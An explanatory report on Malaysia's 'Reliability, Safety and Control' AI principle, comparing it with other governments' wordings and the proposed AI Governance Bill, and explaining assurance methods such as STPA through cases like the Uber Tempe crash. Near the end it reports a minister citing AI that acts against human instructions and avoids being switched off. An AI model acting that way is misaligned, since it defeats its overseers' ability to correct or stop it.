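# Reliability, safety and control in national AI principles, and how AI systems are shown to meet them

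## What reliability, safety, control and assurance mean

"Reliability, Safety and Control" is one of seven principles that Malaysia's government asks developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) to follow. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) set out the principles in its AI roadmap for 2021–2025 and included them again in *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* in September 2024. Under this principle, AI systems should pass robust tests, be fail-safe by default and stay under ultimate human control.

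In its voluntary guidelines, MOSTI postpones operational definitions of the seven principles until Malaysia is further along in adopting AI. The country has no dedicated AI law yet, according to the government's page on *AI Governance & Policy*. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported that a bill with stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems should reach parliament early in 2027. In the meantime, anyone who wants to show that a system satisfies the principle has to borrow definitions from engineering, where reliability, safety and control are three different properties.

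### Three properties that come apart

Reliability is the probability that a system does what people intend it to do, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. If each use fails with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses on average therefore has a 99% chance of getting through 100 uses without a failure, but only about a 37% chance for 10,000. Reliability also depends on the conditions, so a figure measured on dry roads in daylight does not support a claim about driving in snow at night.

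Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. It adds that nobody can establish that a system is entirely free of risk. Somebody must therefore decide how much risk is acceptable before calling a system safe.

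A system can be reliable and still do harm. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor by adding small amounts of catalyst. The requirement for emergencies was "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were". The engineers who wrote it meant process variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve, the software left it open and the reactor overheated. The program would have done the same thing every time. Engineers measure reliability against a written requirement, because a test needs something definite to compare behaviour with. On the programmers' reading of the requirement,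 the software was faultless, even though nobody intended the reactor to overheat.

The opposite case is a system that is safe because it keeps stopping. A driverless shuttle on a factory site that halts whenever its cameras pick up something unfamiliar, for example, would rarely injure anyone but would also deliver very little. Classical safety engineering favours stopping when a system meets conditions outside those that engineers have validated. The defence-research *White paper* (2026) describes this practice and its limit, which is that an aircraft with people on board cannot simply stop. Loss of function is itself the danger there, so the system has to keep working through a fault.

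Control is the ability of people to direct, correct, override or stop a system in time to change the outcome. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 21 metres away at its final speed of 39 miles an hour. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and at that point it relied on the operator to act. She had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and began to steer 0.02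 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

The steering wheel and brake pedal worked, so in one sense the operator had control throughout. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The combination of machine, person and procedure failed. Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles, and although it could check whether the remaining one was watching the road, it rarely did.

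The late handover was also related to the shuttle's problem. Uber's engineers had built in a feature called "action suppression" to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. It delayed any planned braking for one second while it alerted the driver and handed over control, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported. A car that brakes at every false alarm is hardly usable, so the engineers gave up some of the safety that stopping provides and relied on human control to make up for it.

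### Assurance, and what it is not

Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets its requirements, and also the work of producing the evidence and argument for that confidence. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines it in nearly the same words and uses the uncertainty in a measured property to measure how much assurance there is. Kapusta and colleagues add that the confidence holds only while the system operates within its defined scope, and that it must last throughout the system's life. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) emphasizes the audience, describing assurance as something one party gives another through a structured argument that the recipient can examine.

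Testing is narrower than assurance. A test shows how a system behaved on chosen inputs, and it provides assurance only if there is reason to believe that those inputs represent the ones the system will meet in use. In certification, an authorized body formally attests that a product meets a set standard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, treat certification as the eventual use of assurance, where claims about a system rest on an argument, the argument rests on evidence, and a certifier can judge the whole. Certification may not provide assurance if the standard does not fit the product. *White paper* argues that existing safety certification was designed for deterministic systems and does not accommodate the ways AI components fail.

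Trust is an attitude that people can hold with or without good grounds. The survey *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017) therefore describes the goal as helping designers and users to trust a system *appropriately*. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means trusting a system more than its assurance justifies. Kapusta and colleagues note that military operators may make the opposite error and refuse to rely on a system whose reasoning nobody can explain to them. They also call a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in it and have accepted the case for it. This comes close to mixing trust with assurance, because stakeholders can accept a weak case. Their definition of assurance itself, as *grounds* for sufficient confidence, is safer to use.

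### The component and the system

An AI component is the machine-learned part of a larger system, such as the network that detects pedestrians in a vehicle's camera images. The AI system is the component together with the ordinary software, hardware, operators and procedures used with it. Malaysia's official *Practical Guide* makes a similar distinction, defining an AI system as any product, service, process or decision method that an "AI functional unit" materially influences. In an agent built on a language model, the model is the component, and the system also includes the tools the model can call, the permissions it has and the people who approve its actions.

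The distinction matters because safety is largely meaningful only for a system, as *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* puts it. A pedestrian detector has an accuracy but cannot run anybody over. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, show how a safety requirement on the whole can become a requirement on the part. Let S be the set of situations in which the car is safe. The car's control software takes what the perception network reports and acts on it, and for some reports the result will again be a situation in S. Call the set of those reports wp(controller)(S), the "weakest precondition" of the controller. The perception network is then good enough if

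for every situation x in S, perception(x) lies in wp(controller)(S).

The formula requires that, in every safe situation, the network give the controller a report that leads it to keep the car safe. A controller that brakes alike for vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects can tolerate a network that confuses them, and a more cautious controller can tolerate more mistakes by the network. The network's accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the car is safe. The formula is hard to use, however, because someone has to write down S, and Rueß and Burton concede that engineers know very little about how to construct such sets systematically.

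The rest of the system can also catch the component's errors. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) lists what must hold for a machine-learned component, including that its required behaviour is defined and valid, that it behaves that way when deployed, and that it will continue to do so. The list also includes diversity and defence in depth, which reduce how much any one component has to be trusted. The modified Volvo that Uber was operating in Tempe had come from the factory with such a layer of defence, consisting of collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber deactivated both during automated driving without fully replacing them.

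### Why the methods for ordinary software do not carry over

Engineers who write software for aircraft or car brakes start from written requirements for the whole system. They break these down into more detailed requirements for each part and write the code, tracing each piece to the requirement it fulfils. Reviewers then read the code against its requirement, testers exercise each module, and the team joins the modules and repeats the checks until it can validate the complete system. Engineers call this the V-model because they draw the breakdown and the checks as the two arms of a V. Standards such as DO-178C in aviation and ISO 26262 for road vehicles build on it. According to *Autonomics* (2019), engineers make most critical systems predictable at design time by using explicit models of what the system will do.

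Checking code against a specification was never a perfect method. It would not have saved the reactor, because what the programmers wrote down was not what the engineers wanted. Shaw's other example is closer to machine learning. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows machines, with estimated damages of more than $5 billion. The company had validated its last code release in February, but the July file was data, which received less scrutiny than code although it could do just as much damage.

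Nearly all of a trained model's interesting behaviour comes from data. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so developers supply images labelled with the right answers, and a search procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its error on them. These examples take the place of a specification. Rueß and Burton point out that the search can settle on a poor solution, and that the finished network may even give wrong answers for some of the examples. The examples also cannot cover every situation. If engineers describe the operating conditions by n yes-or-no features (rain or dry, night or day, and so on), there are 2ⁿ combinations, so thirty features give more than a billion.

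Traceability is also lost, because no line of code corresponds to the requirement "detect pedestrians". The program that runs the network does generic arithmetic and could equally run a network that recognises cats. A reviewer can confirm that the arithmetic is correct without learning whether the network detects pedestrians. When a tester finds a failure, there is no faulty line to repair, so the developers retrain the network with more examples, which may change its behaviour in cases it previously handled correctly. Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues more generally that machine learning breaks the V-model because its results are probabilistic, while the V-model requires rigorous checks at each stage.

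Neural networks can still be tested, but each test proves less than it would for a conventional program. If a conventional program changes its behaviour at 50 kilometres an hour, a tester can read that in the code, try speeds just below and just above, and reason about the rest. A tester can't read such boundaries in a neural network, and small changes in its input can produce large and erratic changes in its output. A vision network's answer to one image is therefore a poor guide to its answer to a nearly identical one. Rueß and Burton blame the loss of testability on non-determinism, which is slightly misleading, because a vision network with fixed weights will ordinarily give the same answer to the same image every time. Language models often do not, because they choose their words partly at random. Conventional software can also be hard to test. Rueß and Burton mention a NASA study that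 judged a vehicle's acceleration software "untestable" because of the way its parallel processes interacted.

Errors also come in clusters because they share causes, such as an unusual outline, bad light or a gap in the training data. Whatever caused a detector to miss a pedestrian in one camera frame is usually still there in the next. The Tempe system classified the same pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and in 5.6 seconds of tracking never correctly predicted where she was going. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a pedestrian in 1% of frames would miss her in ten frames in a row with probability 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, and a system that checked ten frames before acting would be almost perfect. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes this independence, so an average error rate per frame cannot simply be used as p.

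Rueß and Burton add that traditional safety engineering relies on well-defined operating conditions and a human to fall back on. An automated emergency brake has neither, because it must act faster than a person could, on roads where nobody can list every possible event in advance. They conclude that DO-178C and ISO 26262 do not readily apply to AI systems. Shaw goes further and calls the statistical basis of machine learning "unsound" for rigorous reasoning. That seems too strong, since safety engineers have long used probabilities to assess hardware that wears out. This worked because they had models of how each part fails and how the failure spreads through the system. They mostly lack such models for neural networks, and that is a bigger problem than the use of statistics itself.

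The older methods still work for the parts of the system that engineers programmed by hand. *Autonomics* gives the example of a car that reads traffic signs with a trained network and uses ordinary rules to stay below the speed limit. Reviewers can check the rules in the usual way, but they need another kind of evidence to establish whether the network has read a sign correctly.

### From a principle to a decision

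A principle such as "ultimate controllability by humans" is the first of five steps towards putting a system into use. Engineers then turn the principle into a testable requirement, for instance that a safety operator must be able to halt a shuttle before it reaches a person 40 metres ahead, in at least 999 of 1,000 trials, by day and by night. Trials, simulations and operating records provide evidence of whether the system meets the requirement. Someone then has to argue that this evidence shows the requirement is met, explaining why the trials resemble real service and why the operators in them were no more alert than operators are in daily work. When written down, this argument is called an assurance case. Finally, someone with the authority to do so decides whether to deploy the system.

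Each step can fail even when the others are sound. The reactor's engineers made their mistake in turning the principle into a requirement. CrowdStrike had evidence about its code and treated it as if it also covered its data. In Tempe the last step was also weak. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving applications to test automated vehicles, so the decision to put the car on a public road had no such outside check. Malaysia's guidelines are voluntary, so they too leave the decision to the organisation that wants to use the system.

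## How governments word the requirement

The entry on "Reliability, Safety and Control" in section 2.7.3 of Malaysia's national guidelines is five sentences long. MOSTI phrased some of them as commands and others as encouragement. An organisation that decides for itself whether its system meets the principle has to rely on these sentences.

### The Malaysian text, clause by clause

MOSTI begins by saying that AI systems "must be robustly tested to be reliable, safe and fail-safe by default". Here "robustly" describes the testing. Engineers use robustness for a property of the system, which is how well its performance holds up when inputs are disturbed, unusual or hostile, and they can measure it. There is no agreed measure of a robust test, and MOSTI does not specify how many trials to run, what range of conditions to cover or who should run them. The sentence also implies that testing itself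 makes a system reliable. Trials of a driverless shuttle, for example, improve its reliability only if somebody fixes the faults they reveal.

"Fail-safe", the most technical word in the principle, describes a design in which a failure leaves the system in a harmless state. For example, a railway signal arm returns to "stop" if its control wire snaps. "By default" presumably means that nobody has to select that state first. The requirement assumes that a harmless state exists, which is true of a shuttle on a factory site but not of an aircraft in flight. It also assumes that something detects the failure. When a pedestrian detector misses a person, its output is the same as it would be for an empty road, so the brakes do not come on.

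MOSTI then asks that systems work reliably and consistently "under normal circumstances and unexpected conditions". Reliability is a probability under stated conditions, but nobody has stated the unexpected ones. A tester can make the phrase workable by listing disturbances, such as glare, a covered camera lens or a pallet lying in the road, and trying them on the system, though any disturbance not on the list stays untested. The requirement can also conflict with "fail-safe", because a shuttle that stops at every unfamiliar object is safe but hardly reliable, and MOSTI does not rank the two demands.

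Systems should also respond quickly enough to prevent or limit bad outcomes. How quickly depends on the hazard. During a half-second delay, a shuttle moving at 20 kilometres an hour travels almost three metres, and a car moving at the speed of the Uber vehicle in Tempe travels almost nine.

The principle's opening sentence makes testing compulsory, but MOSTI then only "encourages" developers and end users to carry out testing and certification, along with risk and impact assessments. The principle names no standard to certify against. Including end users is odder still, because elsewhere in the guidelines that group covers people who talk to a virtual assistant on their phones, and they are in no position to certify anything.

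The last sentence is again a command. Autonomous systems "must have safeguards to ensure ultimate controllability by humans", particularly in high-risk areas such as autonomous vehicles and military applications, and wherever human life is at stake. "Ultimate" could mean that people have the final say over what the system does, or only that they can step in as a last resort. The Tempe car would have met the second, weaker standard because its brake pedal worked. MOSTI does not mention the time people need to step in, which mattered in that case.

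MOSTI describes the voluntary guidelines as part of a "self-governance mechanism", for use alongside AI assurance techniques when assessing or auditing a system. The principle is therefore best read as a list of topics for an assessor to cover. It does not specify what result would be good enough.

### One document, several versions

MOSTI wanted the guidelines to build trust. In a 2021–2022 survey that it reproduces, 84% of respondents disagreed that AI applications were secure, and the ministry presents the seven principles as the government's response. The principles can build trust only if readers can find out what they mean, but remarks printed on pages 25 and 26 warn that their meaning varies from section to section, which may cause confusion. The remarks recommend explaining each principle in detail once and having other sections refer to that explanation, with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation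 on AI ethics as a model for the language. They read like consultation comments that somebody pasted from a draft into the final text. One opens with "We would appreciate the clarification", and a passage nearby argues for a fair division of responsibilities for "B2B companies like Salesforce".

The criticism is fair. A summary on page 25 reduces the whole principle to robust testing for reliability and safety, and omits control and failing safely. The separate principle on privacy and security opens by saying that systems should be safe and perform as intended, which repeats the demand for reliability and safety. Human oversight, with definitions of "human-in-the-loop" and two related terms, appears under the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. A chapter on the Rukun Negara, Malaysia's national principles of 1970, places human control under the supremacy of the constitution and the rule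 of law, as a way to prevent autonomous actions that could violate constitutional rights. Part C, which addresses developers and suppliers, has its own shorter version. The numbering is also inconsistent, with transparency as the seventh principle on page 21 and the fifth in the list.

A company could claim compliance with whichever version of the requirement suits it. A good test record would satisfy the summary on page 25, even for a vehicle that nobody can stop.

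### How other governments divide the same demands

MOSTI says its seven principles are in line with those of UNESCO, the OECD and the European Commission, among others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Under "robustness, security and safety", the principles call for systems to function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

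The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Malaysia belongs, approved its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. The guide calls for precautions that let humans intervene, or let the system safely disengage itself, when an AI system makes unsafe decisions. Its example is autonomous vehicles that injure pedestrians. A separate principle on robustness and reliability covers unexpected or erroneous input. The National AI Office's *Governance* page lists both this guide and MOSTI's among the guidelines now in use in Malaysia, so Malaysian developers have two official wordings to choose from.

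The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group for the European Commission, list human oversight and technical robustness as two of seven separate requirements. The robustness requirement includes a fallback plan, such as switching from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one or asking a human operator before continuing. MOSTI's definitions of human-in-the-loop and related terms follow the guidelines' wording almost exactly, but the guidelines do not connect these terms with happiness.

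The British government's five principles, from its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, and Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles of 2019 cover these matters much more briefly. India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, have seven principles, which CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* lists as trust, people first, innovation, fairness, accountability, transparency and safety. The table compares only the wording of the principles, not the longer guidance that some governments have issued with them.

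| Text | Where safety and reliability stand | Where human control stands | Unexpected conditions | A way to stop or override | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2024 | One principle, with control | Same principle; oversight again under human benefit and happiness | Yes, by that name | Implied by "fail-safe" and "ultimate controllability" | No |
| ASEAN, 2024 | Two principles: security and safety; robustness and reliability | Intervention is part of security and safety | Yes: unexpected or erroneous input | Yes: humans intervene or the system disengages | No |
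| OECD, revised 2024 | Robustness, security and safety | Override is part of safety; oversight also under human rights and democratic values | Yes: misuse and adverse conditions | Yes: override, repair, decommission | No |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Technical robustness and safety | Separate requirement on human agency and oversight | Yes: changes in the operating environment | Yes: fallback plan, and a stop button in the checklist | No |
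| United Kingdom, 2023 | Safety, security and robustness | No principle of its own; oversight of supply and use under accountability | No | No | No |
| Australia, 2019 | Reliability and safety | Human oversight under accountability | No | No | No |
| India, 2025 | Safety, resilience and sustainability | Human oversight under "people first" | Partly: systemic shocks | No | No |

Which principle a government puts control under affects how the requirement can be met. If control is part of safety, as for the OECD and ASEAN, it is a function of the machine, and an engineer can build and test an override. If it is part of accountability or human-centred values, it is a duty of people and organisations, who can meet it by appointing someone to oversee the system. Uber had taken both measures in Tempe, and together they still failed. Malaysia puts reliability, safety and control in one principle,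 which at least gives assessors a reason to check the machine and its operator together, though MOSTI does not spell this out.

The OECD's wording is the most useful of the seven for someone who has to write requirements. An engineer can list examples of "foreseeable misuse", whereas "unexpected conditions" has no clear limit. But the OECD also hedges by saying that the means of override should exist "as appropriate" and that the risks should not be "unreasonable". Australia's wording is the least useful. Under its principle, systems should reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose, but a system can do that in normal use even if there is no plan for when something goes wrong.

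The absence of numbers is easier to defend, because the same principle has to cover a chatbot that recommends films and a shuttle that carries people, and no single failure rate would make sense for both. It becomes a problem when nobody sets a number for particular uses. The UK left that work to its existing regulators, without a new law. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator and legislation covering the whole AI supply chain in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, thought that no country yet had an approach fit for purpose.

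Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that organisations should scale their controls to a system's risks and level of autonomy, and should designate who oversees it. It was referring to a January 2026 framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An assessor can tell from this that more autonomy calls for more control, but not how much more.

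### Why shared words do not give shared approval

Governments may use the same word for different requirements. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared high-level AI policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (2023). All five governments emphasise accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, but they define each term slightly differently. CSET warned that these differences could have large effects on interoperability and international norms.

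Reliability, safety and control are not among CSET's six shared words. Governments use different labels for them, from "robustness" to "resilience", and the table shows how much the content of the principles varies too. These differences matter most for mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's approval of a product without repeating the assessment. If an Australian assessor finds that a shuttle satisfies "reliability and safety", a Malaysian authority could conclude that the shuttle does what its makers intended. It could not conclude anything about how the shuttle handles unexpected conditions or whether anyone can stop it, because the Australian principle mentions neither.

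The Malaysian authority could make better use of the measurements. If the Australian file records that an operator halted the shuttle before it reached a dummy 40 metres ahead in 999 of 1,000 trials, and notes the speed, light and road surface, that result means the same thing in both countries. Countries are therefore more likely to recognise each other's test methods and results than each other's principles. The National AI Office's *FAQ* similarly describes international technical standards as benchmarks that help different countries' frameworks fit together. Each country would still have to decide for itself how much risk it accepts, and trials on dry roads near Adelaide would not show how well the shuttle's cameras work in a monsoon.

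MOSTI expects "both convergence and divergence" in how its principles and those of other countries define their terms. This is tolerable in a voluntary text, but less so once a company can break the law by misinterpreting a term.

### From advice to duty in Malaysia

Civil society groups were pressing for more precision before the government proposed its law. *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025), a paper by Sinar Project, a Malaysian group that campaigns for open government, acknowledged that the national framework set out broad ethical principles but argued that it urgently needed "operational assurances".

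The government first responded with another voluntary document, a code of ethics issued in July 2026. According to the National AI Office's *Voluntary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Code Of Ethics (AICE)* page, the code should serve as an "operational bridge" between the seven principles and the design, development and deployment of AI systems. The office also wants the code to take account of sector-specific and national principles "as they emerge". Also in July 2026, it proposed a different set of principles for the planned AI Governance Bill.

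The consultation paper on the Bill came out on 10 July 2026 and was open for comment until the end of the month. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) summarises its five principles as follows:

- protection of human dignity
- transparency and explainability
- clear accountability
- safety and security
- responsible data governance

Developers and deployers would have to show "due regard" for these throughout a system's life. A developer, in the paper's terms, is anyone who materially shapes what the system can do, how well it performs and what limits are built into it. A deployer, which can be the same company, decides whether, where and under what conditions to use it.

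"Due regard" is a weaker requirement than the one the government had announced six months earlier. In January the deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, promised a statutory duty of care for those who develop and implement AI systems, according to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Introduce Statutory Duty Of Care For Implementing Parties* (2026). A duty of care usually obliges a person to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and a court can find that the precautions fell short. Due regard, as the consultation paper explains it, means actively applying the principles in proportion to the system's nature, context and potential impact. A shuttle company could probably show due regard if it had weighed the risk to pedestrians before choosing a cheap sensor. Under a duty of care, a court would consider more directly whether the sensor was good enough. The Bill could still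 contain both duties, and "actively applying" the principles does mean more than recording that they were considered.

The paper sorts systems into three tiers of risk. Tier 1 covers systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm, which the Bill would prohibit. Tier 2, high risk, covers systems that create a risk of harm without such intent. Tier 3 covers systems with no foreseeable material harm. Harm includes at least death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of fundamental liberty and the breach of any written law. A risk is assessed by the likelihood, severity and scale of the harm, how long it would last and whether it could be undone.

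Intent separates Tier 1 from Tier 2. A system that nobody meant to cause harm belongs in Tier 2 however dangerous it is, as Uber's car would have. The boundary between Tier 2 and Tier 3 is unclear, because the paper doesn't specify how probable or severe a harm must be to count as high risk. Almost every system creates some risk of harm, so Tier 2, read literally, would include most of Tier 3. *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership, reports that the paper's examples of high-risk uses are clinical care, welfare decisions, employment and critical infrastructure. Those examples don't include vehicles, although MOSTI had named them first among its high-risk areas and a shuttle could cause bodily injury.

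The duties are more specific for high-risk systems. Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, lists risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation, but not testing. The consultation paper mentions testing mainly as something a new Central AI Authority would support, and as the purpose of "sandboxes", supervised environments where companies can try out a system before the full rules apply. CyberPeace contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be assessed before they reach the market.

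Developers and deployers would also have to report incidents, and members of the public could complain to the authority directly. Incidents are defined broadly to include failures, weaknesses, misuse and unexpected effects that could cause harm, even if they did not, so a shuttle that stopped just short of a pedestrian would count. A report should describe what happened, any foreseeable harm, the measures taken to contain it, the root cause if there is one, and the repair. These reports would help identify patterns, but they would not show how reliable a system is. The required details do not include how often the system ran without an incident, so ten near misses in a hundred trips would look the same as ten in a million.

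### What happened to "reliability" and "control"

MOSTI's principle names reliability, safety and control, but only safety is still in the name of a principle in the consultation paper, which pairs it with security. Access Partnership calls the same principle "safety and resilience", so even people summarising the same document had not settled on one label.

The paper mentions reliability only under data governance. It says that the quality, integrity, provenance and security of data directly affect how reliable, fair and trustworthy a system is, and it therefore requires developers and deployers to ensure data are fit for purpose. But reliability also depends on factors unrelated to data, such as the Tempe car's one-second delay before braking. A company could fully satisfy the data principle without estimating how often its system fails.

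The new paper places control under human dignity and changes its meaning. AI systems must not undermine meaningful human agency or put important decisions beyond human review. A person can review a refused loan or a welfare payment a week later and reverse the decision, but review comes too late to stop a vehicle that is about to hit someone. MOSTI's "ultimate controllability" covered that case, though vaguely. The nearest equivalent in the new paper is in the definition of a deployer, who may control a system's monitoring, suspension and withdrawal. That definition does not oblige anyone to build a system that can be suspended in time.

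The Bill also changes the safety principle. Companies would have to anticipate, assess and address risks before they materialise, with precautions proportionate to how foreseeable and severe the harm is. The Bill drops "fail-safe by default" and refers to foreseeable harm instead of unexpected conditions. Foreseeability is an old legal idea that courts can apply, and it spares companies the impossible task of preparing for every unexpected condition. However, rare, strange events, which neural networks handle worst, would call for less precaution unless somebody had thought of them beforehand. The Bill would also exempt systems used solely for national defence or security, although MOSTI singled out military applications as an area where human control matters most.

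The high-risk tier partly makes up for this, because its duties include human oversight and monitoring. The definition of a developer also helps, because it includes anyone who modifies a system after deployment. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave the reason in parliament in June, saying that a system that was safe at first can become risky when someone modifies it, connects it to other systems or uses it in a new context or on a different group of users, Bernama reported.

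Gobind's later statements suggest that the missing words may return. The safeguards he announced for high-risk systems on 5 October 2026 include testing, according to The Star, a duty missing from Baker McKenzie's July list. On 28 October he told parliament that the government was aware of autonomous AI that acts against human instructions and avoids being switched off, as the AI company Anthropic had reported. He presented the Bill as a response, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. Preventing such behaviour is control in MOSTI's original sense, which none of the five principles in the July paper explicitly mentions.

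The Malaysian bill that will settle the matter has not been published, and its expected date keeps changing. In November 2025 Gobind said the bill was nearly complete, according to The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025). Three months later Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said it was still at an early drafting stage and that a parliamentary select committee would scrutinise it, according to Malay Mail (2026). In September 2026 Gobind said the bill was expected to be brought to parliament by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026).

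Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reported that on 24 November the official was still telling parliament what the Bill would introduce. He added that the government was developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute to research, test and assess AI safety risks and work out evaluation methods and safety standards for the sectors that need them. Neither the guidelines nor the consultation paper contains thresholds. These could come from the institute or from existing regulators, such as those for health or finance, to which the Central AI Authority may delegate some of its powers.

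## Turning the principle into requirements that can be tested

Until a regulator publishes thresholds, whoever builds or buys an AI system has to work them out. Safety engineers usually begin with what the system is for and where it will operate. They then look for hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, divide that risk among the parts and write down what each part must achieve. The driverless factory shuttle, an invented example with invented figures, can illustrate these steps.

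### Purpose and operating conditions

A statement of intended purpose specifies who will use the system and for what. For example, "The shuttle carries staff between the factory's two gates" rules out carrying freight and driving on public roads. An engineer can't derive any requirements from "The shuttle improves mobility" because it doesn't exclude any use.

The operating conditions are the places, inputs, users and circumstances for which the system has to work. Vehicle engineers call them the operational design domain. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) describes this domain as a key to writing formal specifications for AI systems. The shuttle's engineers can specify that the detector has to find a pedestrian when the shuttle is travelling on a marked route at up to 20 kilometres an hour, by day or under the site's lamps, in rain below a stated intensity, with about 20 pedestrians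 crossing in front of it each hour.

Engineers need not test any condition they leave off this list, so they may be tempted to omit the difficult ones. A Malaysian shuttle that excluded heavy rain would be easier to approve but would stand idle on many afternoons. The shuttle must also detect when it has left its operating conditions, which is a separate requirement. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) derives safety requirements for an AI module that detects whether an automated vehicle is still inside its permitted area.

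### Finding the hazards with STPA

Older methods of hazard analysis start from parts that might break, so they would have missed the hazard in the chemical reactor that overheated even though its software ran as written. Nancy Leveson, who described that case, later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. She and John Thomas explain its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

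The analysts first list the losses that are unacceptable to the people involved, such as death or injury, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, so "brake failure" is a possible cause and not a hazard. The handbook also bars the word "unsafe" from descriptions of hazards, because the description is supposed to define what unsafe means. For the shuttle, a suitable hazard is that a person in its path is closer than its stopping distance. At 20 kilometres an hour, with a half-second delay and moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, that distance is about eight metres. The analysts then reverse the hazard to get a constraint on the system, which is that the shuttle must always be able to stop before it reaches a person in its path.

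The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. In the shuttle, a remote operator supervises the driving software, which commands the motor and brakes. Information flows back up through the cameras and the perception network. Each controller acts on a "process model", its picture of the situation, which can be wrong. The analysis treats the AI component's mistakes, such as a missed pedestrian, as sources of error in this model.

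In the third step, the analysts take each command in the diagram and look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. The handbook calls these cases unsafe control actions and sorts them into four types. For the shuttle's brake command they might look like this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The software does not brake when a person is in the path | It must brake whenever a person is in the path |
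| Giving the command causes a hazard | The software brakes hard on a clear path and throws a standing passenger to the floor | It must not brake hard when the path is clear |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The software starts braking two seconds after a person steps out | It must start braking within half a second |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The software releases the brake while the person is still crossing | It must hold the brake until the path is clear |

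The second row adds a hazard to the original list, a passenger falling inside the shuttle. Analysts are expected to revise earlier steps in this way. Whether a command is safe also depends on the circumstances. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic brake must act on landing, but the same command during take-off could send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might occur, and why a correct command might have no effect. The aircraft's brake controller, for example, may fail to brake because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly for it to register the touchdown, even though no part is broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can likewise occur in AI systems when every component in the control loop is operating properly. Uber's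 "action suppression", a delay its engineers built in deliberately, is a real example of the third type in the table.

The explanations can lead to design changes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives an example in which pilots may be unreliable at checking distances, so the designers might add an automatic warning. The analysts then repeat the process with the warning included, since it can go wrong too. The lists of unsafe control actions grow quickly. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) identified 27 for a fully automated vehicle and turned one of them into the constraint that the driving platform must always provide a valid trajectory on a highway.

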